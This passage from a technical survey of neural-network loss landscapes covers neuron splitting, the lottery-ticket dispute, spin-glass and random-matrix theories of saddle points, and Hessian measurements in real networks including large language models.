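The global minima become more numerous at 13 neurons, 1.3 times the minimal width. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) puts the crossover at about 1.5 times the minimal width. At four times the minimal width, the inherited families are a negligible share. With several hidden layers of equal width, the ratio for each kind of inherited point is raised to the power of the number of layers, so depth moves each ratio further from one.

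With ten neurons, the global minima are 10! = 3,628,800 separate points, one for each order of the neurons. Şimşek and colleagues proved that adding one extra neuron places them all in one connected set. They also proved that strict saddles of the smaller network produce only strict saddles in the larger one, so widening a network never turns a strict saddle into a local minimum.

Their training runs were consistent with the count. On a task that needed four neurons, all 50 networks with 45 neurons reached a global minimum, but only some of the 50 with five neurons did. In another experiment, with ten neurons and a specially chosen activation function, all 50 networks succeeded. Each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of one of the four necessary neurons or idle.

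But the number of families does not determine how likely a search is to reach each one, because more of the weight space may lead to some families than to others. Martinelli and colleagues add that there may be critical points that do not come from splitting, and that nobody knows what fraction of the inherited saddle points cause trouble. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* that, once the network is wide enough, each added neuron increases the chance of starting within a given small distance of a global minimum.

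Sareen and colleagues also found that splitting can make a minimum rounder. Dividing a neuron equally among m copies multiplies the curvature for its output weight by m and divides the curvature for its input weights by m. In a simple case where the two curvatures are 1 and 16, a split into four copies makes both equal to 4. A search can then use the same step size in both directions. In their experiments with a target network of eight hidden neurons, networks with up to 64 neurons converged in fewer steps as their width increased. They showed that better minima exist but did not prove that training finds them.

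### A three-neuron network that escapes

Martinelli and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism by training networks to imitate one with two inputs and four neurons. The neurons used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. A network with only three neurons stopped at a local minimum with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴. They then returned to that network's starting weights, split the third neuron into two almost identical halves, and trained the resulting four-neuron network. Its loss fell more slowly near the same value, but the two halves then drifted apart, and all four neurons went on to match those of the target network.

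The initial difference between the two output weights was as small as one part in 10¹⁵. The experiment worked even with no deliberate difference, probably because rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic separated the copies.

The escape did not always lead to a global minimum. Splitting a neuron halves the gradient for each copy's input weights, so Martinelli and colleagues repeated the run with a learning rate that corrected for this. The larger network then followed the smaller one's path exactly, approached the saddle point from a different side, and ended in another local minimum. A network that grew from four neurons to five also escaped to a lower local minimum without reaching the global one. Martinelli and colleagues note that one cannot determine in advance how many extra dimensions a network needs to reach the global minimum. The starting weights in these runs led the networks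 close to a particular saddle point, so the runs illustrate the theorems but do not measure how often ordinary training avoids a trap this way.

### The lottery-ticket dispute

Martinelli and colleagues offered the splitting mechanism as a replacement for a popular explanation of why large networks train well. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that a large network contains a small subnetwork, or "winning ticket", that can train successfully by itself from its original starting weights. They also conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible winning tickets, but said they had not tested this. Martinelli and colleagues accept the finding, which many researchers have confirmed, but dispute the conjecture, which other authors have often repeated as if it were established.

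One winning ticket is not always enough, because adding neurons to a network that has one can make training fail. Martinelli and colleagues trained 100 networks of four ReLU neurons on a task that needs four, and seven succeeded. They copied the starting weights of each successful network into a network of five neurons and tried 30 random draws of starting weights for the fifth. Only about 65% of these larger networks succeeded. The four original neurons would have solved the task by themselves, but the fifth changed the network's errors and therefore the gradients that trained the others. The result also complicates the splitting account, because an extra dimension can divert a successful run into a trap as well as open a way out of one.

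A second test measured how failures decline with width. A seven-neuron network contains 35 four-neuron subnetworks. If half of all four-neuron networks failed and the subnetworks succeeded or failed independently, failures would fall from 50% to 3% with five neurons, 0.003% with six and about 3 × 10⁻⁹% with seven. Counting subnetworks by connections instead of neurons gives an even faster decline. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 networks at each width from four to seven neurons and found a far slower decline than either calculation gives, partly because the subnetworks share neurons and their outcomes are therefore not independent.

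They also tested a larger image-classification network. They restored a random selection of the connections removed from its winning tickets, choosing the weights of these connections to oppose the ticket's first learning step. This usually reduced accuracy, except when very few of the original weights remained.

The best defence of the lottery explanation starts from a control in the same experiment. When the restored connections had ordinary random weights, the tickets did as well as before or slightly better. They failed only when the weights were designed to cause harm, and normal training does not start from such weights. The conjecture could therefore be wrong as a universal rule and still describe what usually happens in large networks. The 65% result comes from a network so small that one new neuron increased its width by a quarter. Even there, the success rate was far higher than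 the 7% for random four-neuron starts, although the extra neuron itself accounts for some of that gain.

A defender can also count the tickets differently. Martinelli and colleagues tried two milder versions of the lottery. One counted only subnetworks that share no neurons, so a network of eight neurons holds two tickets of four neurons each. The other treated each neuron as a separate draw and counted a success when enough neurons found the required features. The measured failure rates lay between the predictions of these two versions. Related theories describe training as a race in which neurons that start in a favourable position learn a feature before the others. These theories apply where the neurons hardly affect one another's learning. In all these accounts, greater width helps by providing more good starting points.

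Martinelli and colleagues reply that such versions change what a ticket is and must be defined precisely before anyone can test them. The objection is fair, but the splitting theorems do not predict a success rate either. The experiments rule out the version in which every subnetwork is an independent draw and one winner is enough. They do not show how much of the benefit of width comes from extra escape directions and how much from a better chance of a favourable start.

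### How far the likeness to Conrad's bypass goes

Like Conrad's bypass, neuron splitting uses redundant parts to add dimensions without disrupting what already works. It also buffers changes, as Conrad expected redundancy to do. After an equal split, a small change to one copy's input weights affects the output half as much as the same change to the original neuron would have. If a search changes both copies independently, the typical effect is about 0.71 times that of changing the original.

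The argument from splitting neurons has a firmer basis than Conrad's. He inferred that leaks were likely from May's condition for systems with random interactions, while Fukumizu and Amari gave a matrix that can be calculated for a given network and set of examples. Splitting a neuron also does no harm, since it leaves the loss exactly the same, whereas Conrad thought that an organism with too many ways out of its stable state would break down.

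The likeness is weaker in how the dimensions are used. Conrad imagined a species that was already on a peak and then acquired new components. In ordinary training the width is fixed from the start, and a wide network may never come near the minimum of a narrower one. A few methods split neurons during training, which is closer to what Conrad imagined.

Conrad's bypass is also a complete path to a higher peak, while the theorems guarantee only that the loss decreases near the saddle point. A path down from there may end in another local minimum or in a channel that descends too slowly to follow.

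Splitting also does not always provide the single acceptable steps that Conrad needed. Suppose that the smaller network's loss has a curvature of 3 along an input weight, that A is −1, and that the neuron splits equally. Moving one copy's input weight by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.0025, because it also shifts the copies' average away from its best value. Moving both copies by 0.05 in opposite directions lowers the loss by about 0.00125. As in the linear network with four weights, a search that changes one weight at a time would reject the first move and could not make the second.

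## 2007 to 2015: Why random functions of many variables have mostly saddle points

Neuron splitting explains only the saddle points that a network inherits from narrower networks. Physicists studying disordered materials had a more general argument, in which they treated the landscape as a random function of many variables and worked out what its typical critical point looks like. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) applied it to neural networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, and argued that saddle points are a greater obstacle to training than poor local minima.

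### Coin flips and random matrices

The simplest form of the argument, which Fisher guessed at in 1931 and Thierry-Mieg repeats for neural networks, treats the signs of the N curvatures as independent coin flips, so that one critical point in 2ᴺ is a minimum. But the eigenvalues of a random Hessian are generally not independent. Suppose a 2×2 Hessian has a and c on the diagonal and b off it, all drawn independently from normal distributions centred on zero, with a and c having twice the variance of b. Both eigenvalues are positive only if a and c are positive and ac is greater than b². The first condition alone has a probability of 25%, and the two together have a probability of 14.6%. For a 3×3 Hessian, the probability that all the eigenvalues are positive is 2.5%, compared with 12.5% for coin flips.

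The gap widens with size because the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix repel each other. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, treat them as electric charges on a line, which push each other apart while a spring-like force pulls them all towards zero. Left alone, the charges spread out evenly on both sides of zero, and their density traces a semicircle, as the physicist Eugene Wigner found in the 1950s. About half of the eigenvalues are then positive. Making them all positive is like putting a wall at zero and forcing every charge to one side of it. That squeezes every pair of charges, and there are about N²/2 pairs, so the probability falls roughly as

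exp(−θN²), where θ = (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.2747.

Dean and Majumdar estimated the probability by simulation for matrices with up to about 30 rows and found a best fit for θ of 0.2755. For 100 weights, the formula gives a chance of about one in 10¹¹⁹³, compared with one in 10³⁰ for coin flips.

### Higher critical points have more ways down

Bray and Dean (2006) showed in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* that neither number is right for the critical points of a random function. They studied functions whose height at each point follows a bell curve and is similar at nearby points. The curvatures of such a function in different directions share a part that depends on the height. Where the function is unusually low, its surroundings are probably higher, so it tends to curve upwards in every direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian still form a semicircle,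 but the lower the critical point, the further the semicircle shifts to the right.

Shifting all the charges together doesn't squeeze them, so it is much more likely than forcing them past a wall. By Bray and Dean's formulas, minima make up about e⁻ᴺ of all critical points, or one in 10⁴³ for 100 weights. That makes them rarer than the coin-flip argument suggests, but far more common than if the Hessian were an ordinary random matrix.

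The size of the shift determines the index. Measure heights from the function's average, and call the height at which the whole semicircle becomes positive the threshold. If a critical point lies a fraction t of the way down from the average to the threshold, the fraction of its eigenvalues that are negative is typically

α = [arccos t − t√(1 − t²)]/π.

The next table applies this formula to a function of 100 weights. The last column, calculated from the same shifted semicircle, gives the approximate share of tiny random steps that lower the function.

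| Position of the critical point | Negative eigenvalues | Random steps that lead down |
|---|---|---|
| Above the average (t = −0.5) | 80% | Nearly all |
| At the average (t = 0) | 50% | Half |
| A quarter of the way to the threshold | 34% | One in 5,000 |
| Halfway to the threshold | 20% | One in a trillion |
| Below the threshold | None | None |

Dauphin and colleagues relied on this relation between height and index. A high critical point almost certainly has many escape directions, and only low ones are likely to be minima. For random search, the last column matters more, because a random step mixes all 100 directions. Halfway to the threshold, 20 of them lead down, but the other 80 curve upwards more strongly on average, and a random step nearly always raises the loss. The odds of a step lowering the loss get worse as the number of weights grows. They would be different for a network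 whose curvatures do not form a semicircle, for instance if most were close to zero.

Bray and Dean's function does not describe every complicated landscape. Near the threshold, α grows as the 3/2 power of the height above it, whereas most simulations of glass-forming materials had found a straight-line relation. Bray and Dean suggested that glasses might have a different kind of landscape, or that the simulations, which started from a material in equilibrium, had found an unrepresentative sample of critical points.

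In *Replica Symmetry Breaking Condition Exposed by Random Matrix Calculation of Landscape Complexity*, Fyodorov and Williams added a smooth bowl to the random function, which keeps a search from wandering off to infinity. The simplest such bowl has the same form as the penalty on large weights that is common in network training. A steep enough bowl overwhelms the random bumps, and the average number of critical points no longer grows exponentially with N. Below a critical steepness, the numbers of saddle points and minima both grow exponentially. Just below that threshold, the number of minima grows much more slowly, and the exponentially numerous saddle points have only a tiny fraction of negative eigenvalues, so a slightly rugged landscape lacks saddle points with many downhill directions.

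### Rare minima and good minima

Dauphin and colleagues concluded from this theory that minima are rare among critical points, and that the minima that do exist have a loss close to the lowest possible. Neither claim implies the other, though people often treat them as one. For example, every second critical point of cos x is a minimum, so its minima are common, yet they all have the lowest possible value.

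The opposite case is worse for a search. Suppose the loss is the sum of 100 copies of the curve with two dips, x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 + 2, with one copy for each of 100 weights. Each copy has two minima and one maximum, so the sum has 3¹⁰⁰ critical points, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are minima, or about one in 4 × 10¹⁷. Although minima are so rare, most of them are poor. A typical one has about half of its weights in the wrong dip and a loss of about 98, twice the lowest possible loss of 49. A search that takes small downhill steps from a random start will end at a minimum like this, because each weight moves to the bottom of the dip it started in.

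The example also shows why the rarity of local minima is a weak answer to the local-minimum objection. A search moves downhill, past saddle points, until it can go no further, rather than picking critical points at random, so it may well end at a minimum even if nearly all critical points are saddle points.

In Bray and Dean's theory, minima are always rare, and most have heights close to one value that doesn't depend on the size of the region. A larger region has more minima, however, and the lowest of them is lower, so the gap between a typical minimum and the best one is wider. A small enough region almost surely has no minima. By their formulas, a box whose sides are between about 37% and 100% of a certain critical length almost surely has no minima but still has exponentially many saddle points, and its lowest point lies on its boundary.

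### Turning a network into a random polynomial

Anna Choromanska, Yann LeCun and three colleagues at New York University tried to explain why the loss of a neural network should behave like a random function. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), they connected the loss to the spherical spin glass, a model from the physics of magnets whose atoms interact at random.

They began with an exact formula for the output of a ReLU network without biases, which is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. If every neuron on a path is on, the path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it, and otherwise it contributes nothing. The output of a network with H layers of weights is therefore a polynomial of degree H in the weights, with terms that switch on and off. For example, a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has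 11,100 weights and 100,000 paths, with three weights on each path.

Several assumptions turn this formula into a spin glass:

- The inputs are random numbers from a bell curve, and every path has its own independent input. In the example network, 10,000 paths share each of the ten inputs.
- Every path is on with the same probability, whatever the inputs are. In a real network, the inputs and the weights determine which paths are on.
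- The network has only a few distinct weights, and these are spread evenly over its connections, so that every product of H weights occurs equally often. The number of distinct weights, Λ, is the Hth root of the number of paths, which is about 46 for the example network.
- The squares of the weights have a fixed sum, which confines the weights to the surface of a sphere.
- The loss is either the absolute error or the hinge loss, which is zero once the output is on the correct side by a sufficient margin. The point at which the hinge loss switches to zero is also random and independent of the output.

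Apart from constants, the loss of a network with three layers of weights is then

L = (1/Λ) Σ Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢwⱼwₖ,

where i, j and k each run from 1 to Λ and the coefficients Xᵢⱼₖ are independent random numbers.

Choromanska and colleagues offered some evidence that few distinct weights are enough. They cited earlier findings that up to 95% of the weights in some networks were redundant. They also trained a network on images of handwritten digits with only three possible values for each weight, and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy. But this experiment doesn't quite test the assumption, because the training procedure could choose which of the three values to give each connection, whereas in the spin glass the arrangement is fixed and only the 46 or so values can change.

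The last assumption is more serious because it means the correct answers affect at most a constant in the loss. The landscape is therefore the same whether the examples follow a learnable rule or have random labels. The formula also omits the number of training examples, so the model cannot represent over-parameterisation.

### The band of low minima

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, had already calculated the spin glass's average number of critical points at each height and index. For three layers of weights, the average total grows as 2^(N/2), where N is the dimension (Λ in the network version), and the fraction that are minima is about e^(−N/3). With N = 1,000, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ critical points, and about one in 10¹⁴⁵ is a minimum. This fraction is larger than the coin-flip argument predicts, but it falls towards the e⁻ᴺ of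 Bray and Dean as the degree of the polynomial increases.

The heights of the critical points are more informative. The lowest point is near −E₀N, and there is a threshold at −E∞N, where

E∞ = 2√((H − 1)/H).

Above the threshold, the number of escape directions at every critical point almost certainly grows with N. Minima and saddle points with only a few escape directions occur only in the band between the two heights. Within this band, the lowest layer contains only minima, the next contains minima and saddle points with one escape direction, and so on up to the threshold.

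Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that a search easily gets past the high saddle points and comes down to the band, where any minimum is nearly as good as the best. Their theorems do not prove this, because they count critical points and do not follow a search. Within the band, minima greatly outnumber saddle points, and getting from one minimum to a much better one means climbing over a barrier whose height grows with N, which takes an exponentially long time. The model therefore supports the claim that getting stuck near the bottom does little harm, but not the claim that there is always a way down.

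Stopping at a typical local minimum does more harm in deeper networks, because most minima lie near the top of the band and the band widens as layers are added. For three layers of weights, E₀ is about 1.657 and E∞ is about 1.633, so even a minimum at the top of the band is within 1.5% of the lowest possible, measured from the average height. For ten layers, the same equations give 2.135 and 1.897, a gap of 11%.

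With two layers of weights, the polynomial is quadratic and there is no band. It has 2N critical points. Only two are minima, and both are global. Choromanska and colleagues compared a simulated spin glass with trained networks that had one hidden layer, and so two layers of weights. Their theory predicts this simpler landscape for those networks, so the resemblance they found is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears.

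Auffinger and colleagues calculated averages, which a few unusual functions with huge numbers of critical points could distort. According to later work described in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026), the typical number of critical points in the band grows at the same exponential rate as the average for polynomials of a single degree. *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (2025) reports the same layers in random functions on flat space if the region is large enough, so the layers are not peculiar to the sphere.

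### Attempts to relax the assumptions

Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the connection to neural networks rested on "possibly unrealistic assumptions". Later that year, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked other researchers to find out whether some of these assumptions could be dropped.

Kawaguchi gave a partial answer in 2016. His theorem for ReLU networks applies to real data and does not require the inputs to be independent, or the weights to take few distinct values or lie on a sphere. But it still assumes that the ReLUs switch on and off at random, which in effect makes the network linear. According to *Spurious Local Minima of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), his two remaining assumptions are weaker versions of two that Choromanska and colleagues had made.

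Other researchers extended the model to more kinds of network without making the assumptions more realistic. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) covers networks in which signals can skip layers, so the polynomial has terms of several degrees. It states that the assumptions behind the spin glass "do not hold" and serve only to make the analysis possible.

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, replaced the ReLU with any function that straight pieces can approximate closely, and allowed several outputs. The average number of critical points grew at exactly the same exponential rate as before, and nearly the same bands appeared. This is reassuring, because a theory that worked only for ReLUs would be suspect. But they pointed out that it is also a limitation, since the choice of activation function can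 greatly affect how well a real network trains but has almost no effect in the model.

They also tested the assumption about random switches, which implies that every neuron is on for about the same fraction of the inputs. They measured these fractions in two kinds of network, before and after training, using both random inputs and images of handwritten digits. In an untrained fully connected network with random inputs, the fractions were fairly similar. In the other ReLU cases, including all the trained networks, they varied widely from neuron to neuron. The assumption is therefore most plausible before training, and fails at the low losses where the theory predicts a band of good minima.

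Baskerville and colleagues raised a further doubt that would remain even if every assumption held. The theory describes all the critical points of a landscape, of which there are exponentially many, but a training run takes far fewer steps and visits only a small part of the landscape. The critical points that the run comes near may have little in common with the typical one, and Baskerville and colleagues cited some evidence for this.

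In their November 2026 review of the field, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng describe the independence and redundancy assumptions as still unverified for practical networks.

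## Since 2014: What has been measured in real networks

In the theory of random functions, critical points with a higher loss have a larger index. In 2014 Dauphin and colleagues tested whether this holds in small neural networks, and believed they were the first to do so. Their result revived interest in the curvature of loss landscapes, but a re-examination in 2020 raised doubts about whether the points they measured were critical points.

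### The first test

Dauphin and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). They shrank the images to 10 × 10 pixels to keep the networks small.

Dauphin and colleagues ran 200 searches for critical points on MNIST. Half began from weights that a network had passed through in its first 20 epochs of training, with a little random noise added, and half began from random weights. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 epochs and searched from weights saved along the way. They then plotted the loss at each critical point against the fraction of Hessian eigenvalues that were negative. The points lay close to a single rising curve, as Bray and Dean's theory predicts. The eigenvalue distribution was not quite a semicircle, but it shifted towards negative values as the loss rose. At every point, many eigenvalues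 were close to zero, which Dauphin and colleagues took as a sign of a surrounding plateau.

Dauphin and colleagues used Newton's method for these searches. It divides the slope along each eigenvector by the curvature there and subtracts the result from the current position. In their example 5x² − y², starting at x = 0.2, y = 0.1, the slopes are 2 and −0.2 and the curvatures are 10 and −2. Newton's method therefore subtracts 0.2 from x and 0.1 from y and lands exactly on the saddle point. The step along y goes uphill because the curvature there is negative. Gradient descent would have been useless for these searches because it would have increased y and moved away from the saddle point.

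This makes Newton's method a poor way to train networks with many saddle points. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the size of the curvature and ignoring its sign. From the same starting point, their saddle-free Newton method still moves x to 0 but moves y to 0.2, twice as far from the saddle point. It did about as well as gradient descent and the ordinary Newton method on the smallest networks, and its advantage grew with the size of the network. On a network with seven hidden layers that learned to reproduce images of digits, gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. The new method continued from there and reached 0.57, better than the previous record of 0.69, so gradient descent had not stalled at a local minimum.

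### Points that are flat but not critical

Newton's method reliably converges to critical points only if the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, and the Hessians of neural networks usually have many. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed how this makes the method fail. Newton's method uses the curvature to calculate the step that should bring the slope to zero. Where the loss is a straight incline along the gradient, moving in that direction should not change the slope, so the calculated step is zero. Frye and colleagues call such a place gradient-flat.

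They illustrate this with a function of two variables, but one of them is enough to show the problem. The curve x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 40 has a single critical point, its minimum at x = −3, where the height is 6.25. At x = 1.41 the curvature is zero, the slope is 3.34 and the height is 47.7. The slope is steeper on both sides of this point, so a method that tries to make the slope as small as possible can settle there. Gradient descent would continue past it to the minimum.

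Frye and colleagues first checked their search method, a modern version of Newton's method, on a linear network, where Baldi and Hornik's theorem gives all the critical points. The method found these points and reproduced the true relation between loss and index, provided they accepted only points where the squared length of the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰. When they stopped the searches at 10⁻², the relation was badly wrong. On the same network with non-linear neurons, no search converged in the way the theory of Newton's method predicts.

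Their main test used a network with two hidden layers that learned to reproduce 10,000 images of digits, each shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Of 100 searches, 14 ended at probable critical points, 28 in gradient-flat regions, and 58 at points that were neither. All but one passed through a point where at least half of the gradient lay in flat directions.

They then plotted loss against index for the most gradient-flat point in each search, and the 2014 curve reappeared, although most of these points were not critical. The few probable critical points did not fit the curve. They had the same loss as a network with all its weights set to zero, and a low but nonzero index.

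Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient was at the points they counted. In one of their graphs, the saddle-free method appears to have stopped with a gradient only about ten times smaller than during training, so Frye and colleagues thought the 2014 points were probably gradient-flat too. They could not repeat the original searches exactly because the 2014 paper gave too little detail. They argued that the measurements did not support the theory, but they did not claim it was false, and they allowed that good starting weights and training methods might avoid bad minima.

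The 2014 experiment still shows that the loss curves downwards in fewer directions as training lowers it, at least in the nearly flat places that these searches reach. It also shows that the loss can still be lowered from some points where training seems stuck. But it is no longer evidence that local minima with a high loss are rare, because that requires a sample of genuine critical points. Even if the points had been genuine, the sample would have been uneven, since most of the searches started near the path of a training run.

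A gradient-flat point does not trap a local random search, because the loss still slopes there, but the improvement is hard to measure. In one of Frye and colleagues' searches, the squared length of the gradient settled at 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the slope was about 0.0045. With 10,000 weights, a random step of length 0.01 on such a slope would typically change the loss by less than a millionth.

### Straight lines from start to finish

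In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014), Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe used a method that did not require finding critical points. They trained networks in the usual way, then measured the loss at points along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. The loss generally fell along the whole line. They concluded that "a single coarse line search could do a good job" of training the network if the right direction were known, and took this as further evidence that local minima were not a serious problem.

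Later experiments showed that the result depends on the task. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirmed it for MNIST but not for larger networks. In networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, the loss stayed flat and the answers were no better than guesses until close to the end of the line. In a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, this lasted until the very end. However, *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) tested networks that learn to solve physical equations, using three sizes of starting weights, and the loss fell steadily in all 60 trials.

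*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) proposed comparing such lines by the largest rise in loss from any point to a later one. But the shape of the line may not reveal much about training. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) varied the data, starting weights and training method for an image classifier, and found some cases that fitted the expected link between a smooth line and successful training and others that did not.

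A hump on the line to the solution need not matter, because a curved valley can lead around it, as in the two-weight example of Conrad's bypass. A line without a hump also does not rule out traps elsewhere. The experiment uses the end point of a successful run, so it gives little evidence about finding that direction. In a network with a million weights, a step in a random direction typically moves only about a thousandth of its length along the line to the solution.

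### Where training stops

Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, examined the points where training ended. Their networks had one hidden layer of 25 ReLUs. The MNIST network had 19,885 weights, about the most for which they could calculate the full Hessian. They trained it with several versions of gradient descent until the error had almost stopped changing. The table gives the average number of Hessian eigenvalues of each sign over eight runs.

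| Training method | Positive | Near zero | Negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 15,877 | 1,620 | 2,383 | 96.4% |
| Adam | 15,958 | 1,625 | 2,274 | 96.0% |
| Adagrad | 15,136 | 1,625 | 3,123 | 95% |
| Gradient descent with added noise | 15,546 | 1,625 | 2,713 | 96.5% |

When training stopped, about one in eight eigenvalues of the Hessian was negative, even with the noisy method from *Escaping From Saddle Points*. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also stopped with hundreds of negative eigenvalues. Sankar and Balasubramanian concluded that successful networks end at saddle points with many flat directions, and that these "good saddles" are good enough.

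Dozens of pixels near the border are black in every MNIST image, so the 25 weights attached to each one never affect the loss and neither trap a search nor help it. These weights, rather than a plateau in the landscape, probably account for most of the flat directions. The figure of 1,625 is exactly 65 × 25, which fits this explanation.

The negative eigenvalues do not prove that training ended at a saddle point either, because the slope may not have reached zero. For example, the loss (1 − ab)² has Hessian eigenvalues of 4.06 and −0.02 at a = b = 1.005, even though the loss there is only 0.0001 and a global minimum, (1, 1), is a short step downhill. The Hessian of a typical network loss is the sum of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, and a second part proportional to the network's remaining errors. Any negative curvature must therefore come from the second part,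 and it fades as the errors shrink.

Measurements fit this explanation. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) examined networks trained far beyond the point where the loss stopped improving noticeably. Some negative eigenvalues remained, but they were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. Sagun and colleagues thought training might eventually reach a local minimum, possibly after an exponentially long time. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) found that the sum of the negative eigenvalues was proportional to the training loss.

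Sagun and colleagues also varied the number of hidden neurons. As the network grew, the number of large positive eigenvalues and the percentage of negative eigenvalues stayed the same, so a wider network had more escape directions in total. They measured the eigenvalues at the end of training, so the results do not show whether the extra weights had provided an escape from a trap earlier.

### A nearly complete map of exclusive-or

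Researchers can hope to list all the minima only for very small networks. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried to do this for networks that learned the exclusive-or with one to six hidden neurons and at most 32 weights. They borrowed their methods from chemistry, where researchers map the stable shapes of a molecule and the passes between them. One of these methods, basin-hopping, is partly a random search. It changes all the weights at random, goes downhill to the nearest minimum, and then accepts or rejects the new position according to its loss. They searched for minima and for saddle points of index one, which are the passes between minima, but not for those of higher index. They added a penalty on large weights, which removes flat directions and makes each minimum a distinct point.

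The number of minima grew rapidly with the number of hidden neurons. The number of passes grew even faster, so the ratio of saddle points to minima rose, as the theory predicts. Adding dimensions created more places to stop, but the quality of the minima improved. With one or two hidden neurons, some minima misclassified the data. With three or more and a weak penalty, every minimum fitted all four input patterns, except the one where all the weights are zero.

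The penalty causes the exception. Neither input alone predicts the exclusive-or, so moving the hidden neurons' weights slightly away from zero does not change the fit to second order. The penalty raises the loss in every direction, which makes the origin a minimum. In the network with one hidden neuron, however, the pass leading out of this minimum is only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ higher than the minimum itself. A random search with steps of ordinary size would jump across such a shallow dip, so the number of minima can greatly exceed the number that would trap the search.

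Mehta and colleagues also found a clear case of the change that Anderson described in 1993. When spare neurons with zero weights are present, the solution that uses only two neurons becomes a saddle point with one escape direction for each spare neuron, or four in the six-neuron network. But at some penalty strengths, a solution that used three neurons remained a minimum in larger networks, with the spare neurons disconnected.

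### Curvature in large language models

The Hessian of a model with 150 million weights has more than 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. Researchers can still multiply it by a vector, using about as much computation as two gradient calculations. The Lanczos method repeats this multiplication to estimate how the eigenvalues are distributed, and more repetitions reveal smaller eigenvalues. These measurements describe the curvature at a model's current weights but do not locate critical points.

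The first measurements on very large models were coarse. *HessFormer* (2025) examined a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights but was limited to about ten iterations, because numerical errors produced spurious eigenvalues beyond that. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also used ten iterations on OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights. They found very large negative eigenvalues and inferred that directions of steep descent remained. They measured the loss on short passages from Wikipedia and called the result "only indicative" because they did not know what data OpenAI had used. The downhill directions they found may therefore not lower the loss that OpenAI's training minimized.

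Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a smaller language model, with about 150 million weights, and measured its curvature in more detail. They used 1,200 repetitions, enough to resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest, and found negative eigenvalues at every stage they examined. They also measured the curvature after the rescaling that Adam applies to each weight, which better describes the landscape Adam moves through. The negative eigenvalues were then as large in magnitude as the positive ones when each training step used 64 sequences of text, and significantly larger with 1,024. The directions of negative curvature lay almost entirely in the weights leading into one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is neurons that are almost never active, because Adam divides their tiny gradients by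 numbers close to zero, which magnifies the curvature.

A second test replaced the loss at various stages of training with a bowl that had the same slope and the Gauss–Newton part of the curvature, then continued training on the bowl. This approximation leaves out negative curvature. When started 90% of the way through training, it predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for most or all of the remaining run. When started halfway, it was accurate for at most 2% of the run. Late in training, then, negative curvature had little effect on progress. The failure from the halfway point does not show that saddle points mattered there, because the bowl also omits any change in curvature as the weights move.

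*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that, after the first phase of training, the strongest negative curvature in language models was at most a tenth of the strongest positive curvature. A random step with equal components along these two directions raises the loss along the positive one at least ten times as much as it lowers it along the negative one. Negative curvature also depends on the examples. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) measured the curvature in 24 selected directions while adapting a trained language model to a new task. A balanced selection of examples left no negative eigenvalues by the end, while two other selections left an average of 3 and 4.3 negative eigenvalues, respectively.

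Plateaus like those Dauphin and colleagues described also appear in models whose weights are stored with only a few bits each to save memory. Training such models is slow. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WinQ*, studied a version of Llama 3 with about a billion weights. Positive and negative eigenvalues were about equally common, and after 80,000 steps 41% were nearly zero with three bits per weight, 55% with two and 63% with one. Li and colleagues conclude that training gets stuck in flat regions around saddle points. They made training 1.5 to 4 times faster by adding random noise to the weights when calculating each gradient and periodically moving the stored weights closer to their rounded values. The gradient was small but not zero, so, as in Frye and colleagues' searches, the flat region need not contain a saddle point. The faster training shows that the loss could still decrease from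 the plateau, and that gradient descent was decreasing it slowly.

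## Since 2016: Proofs that bad local minima survive

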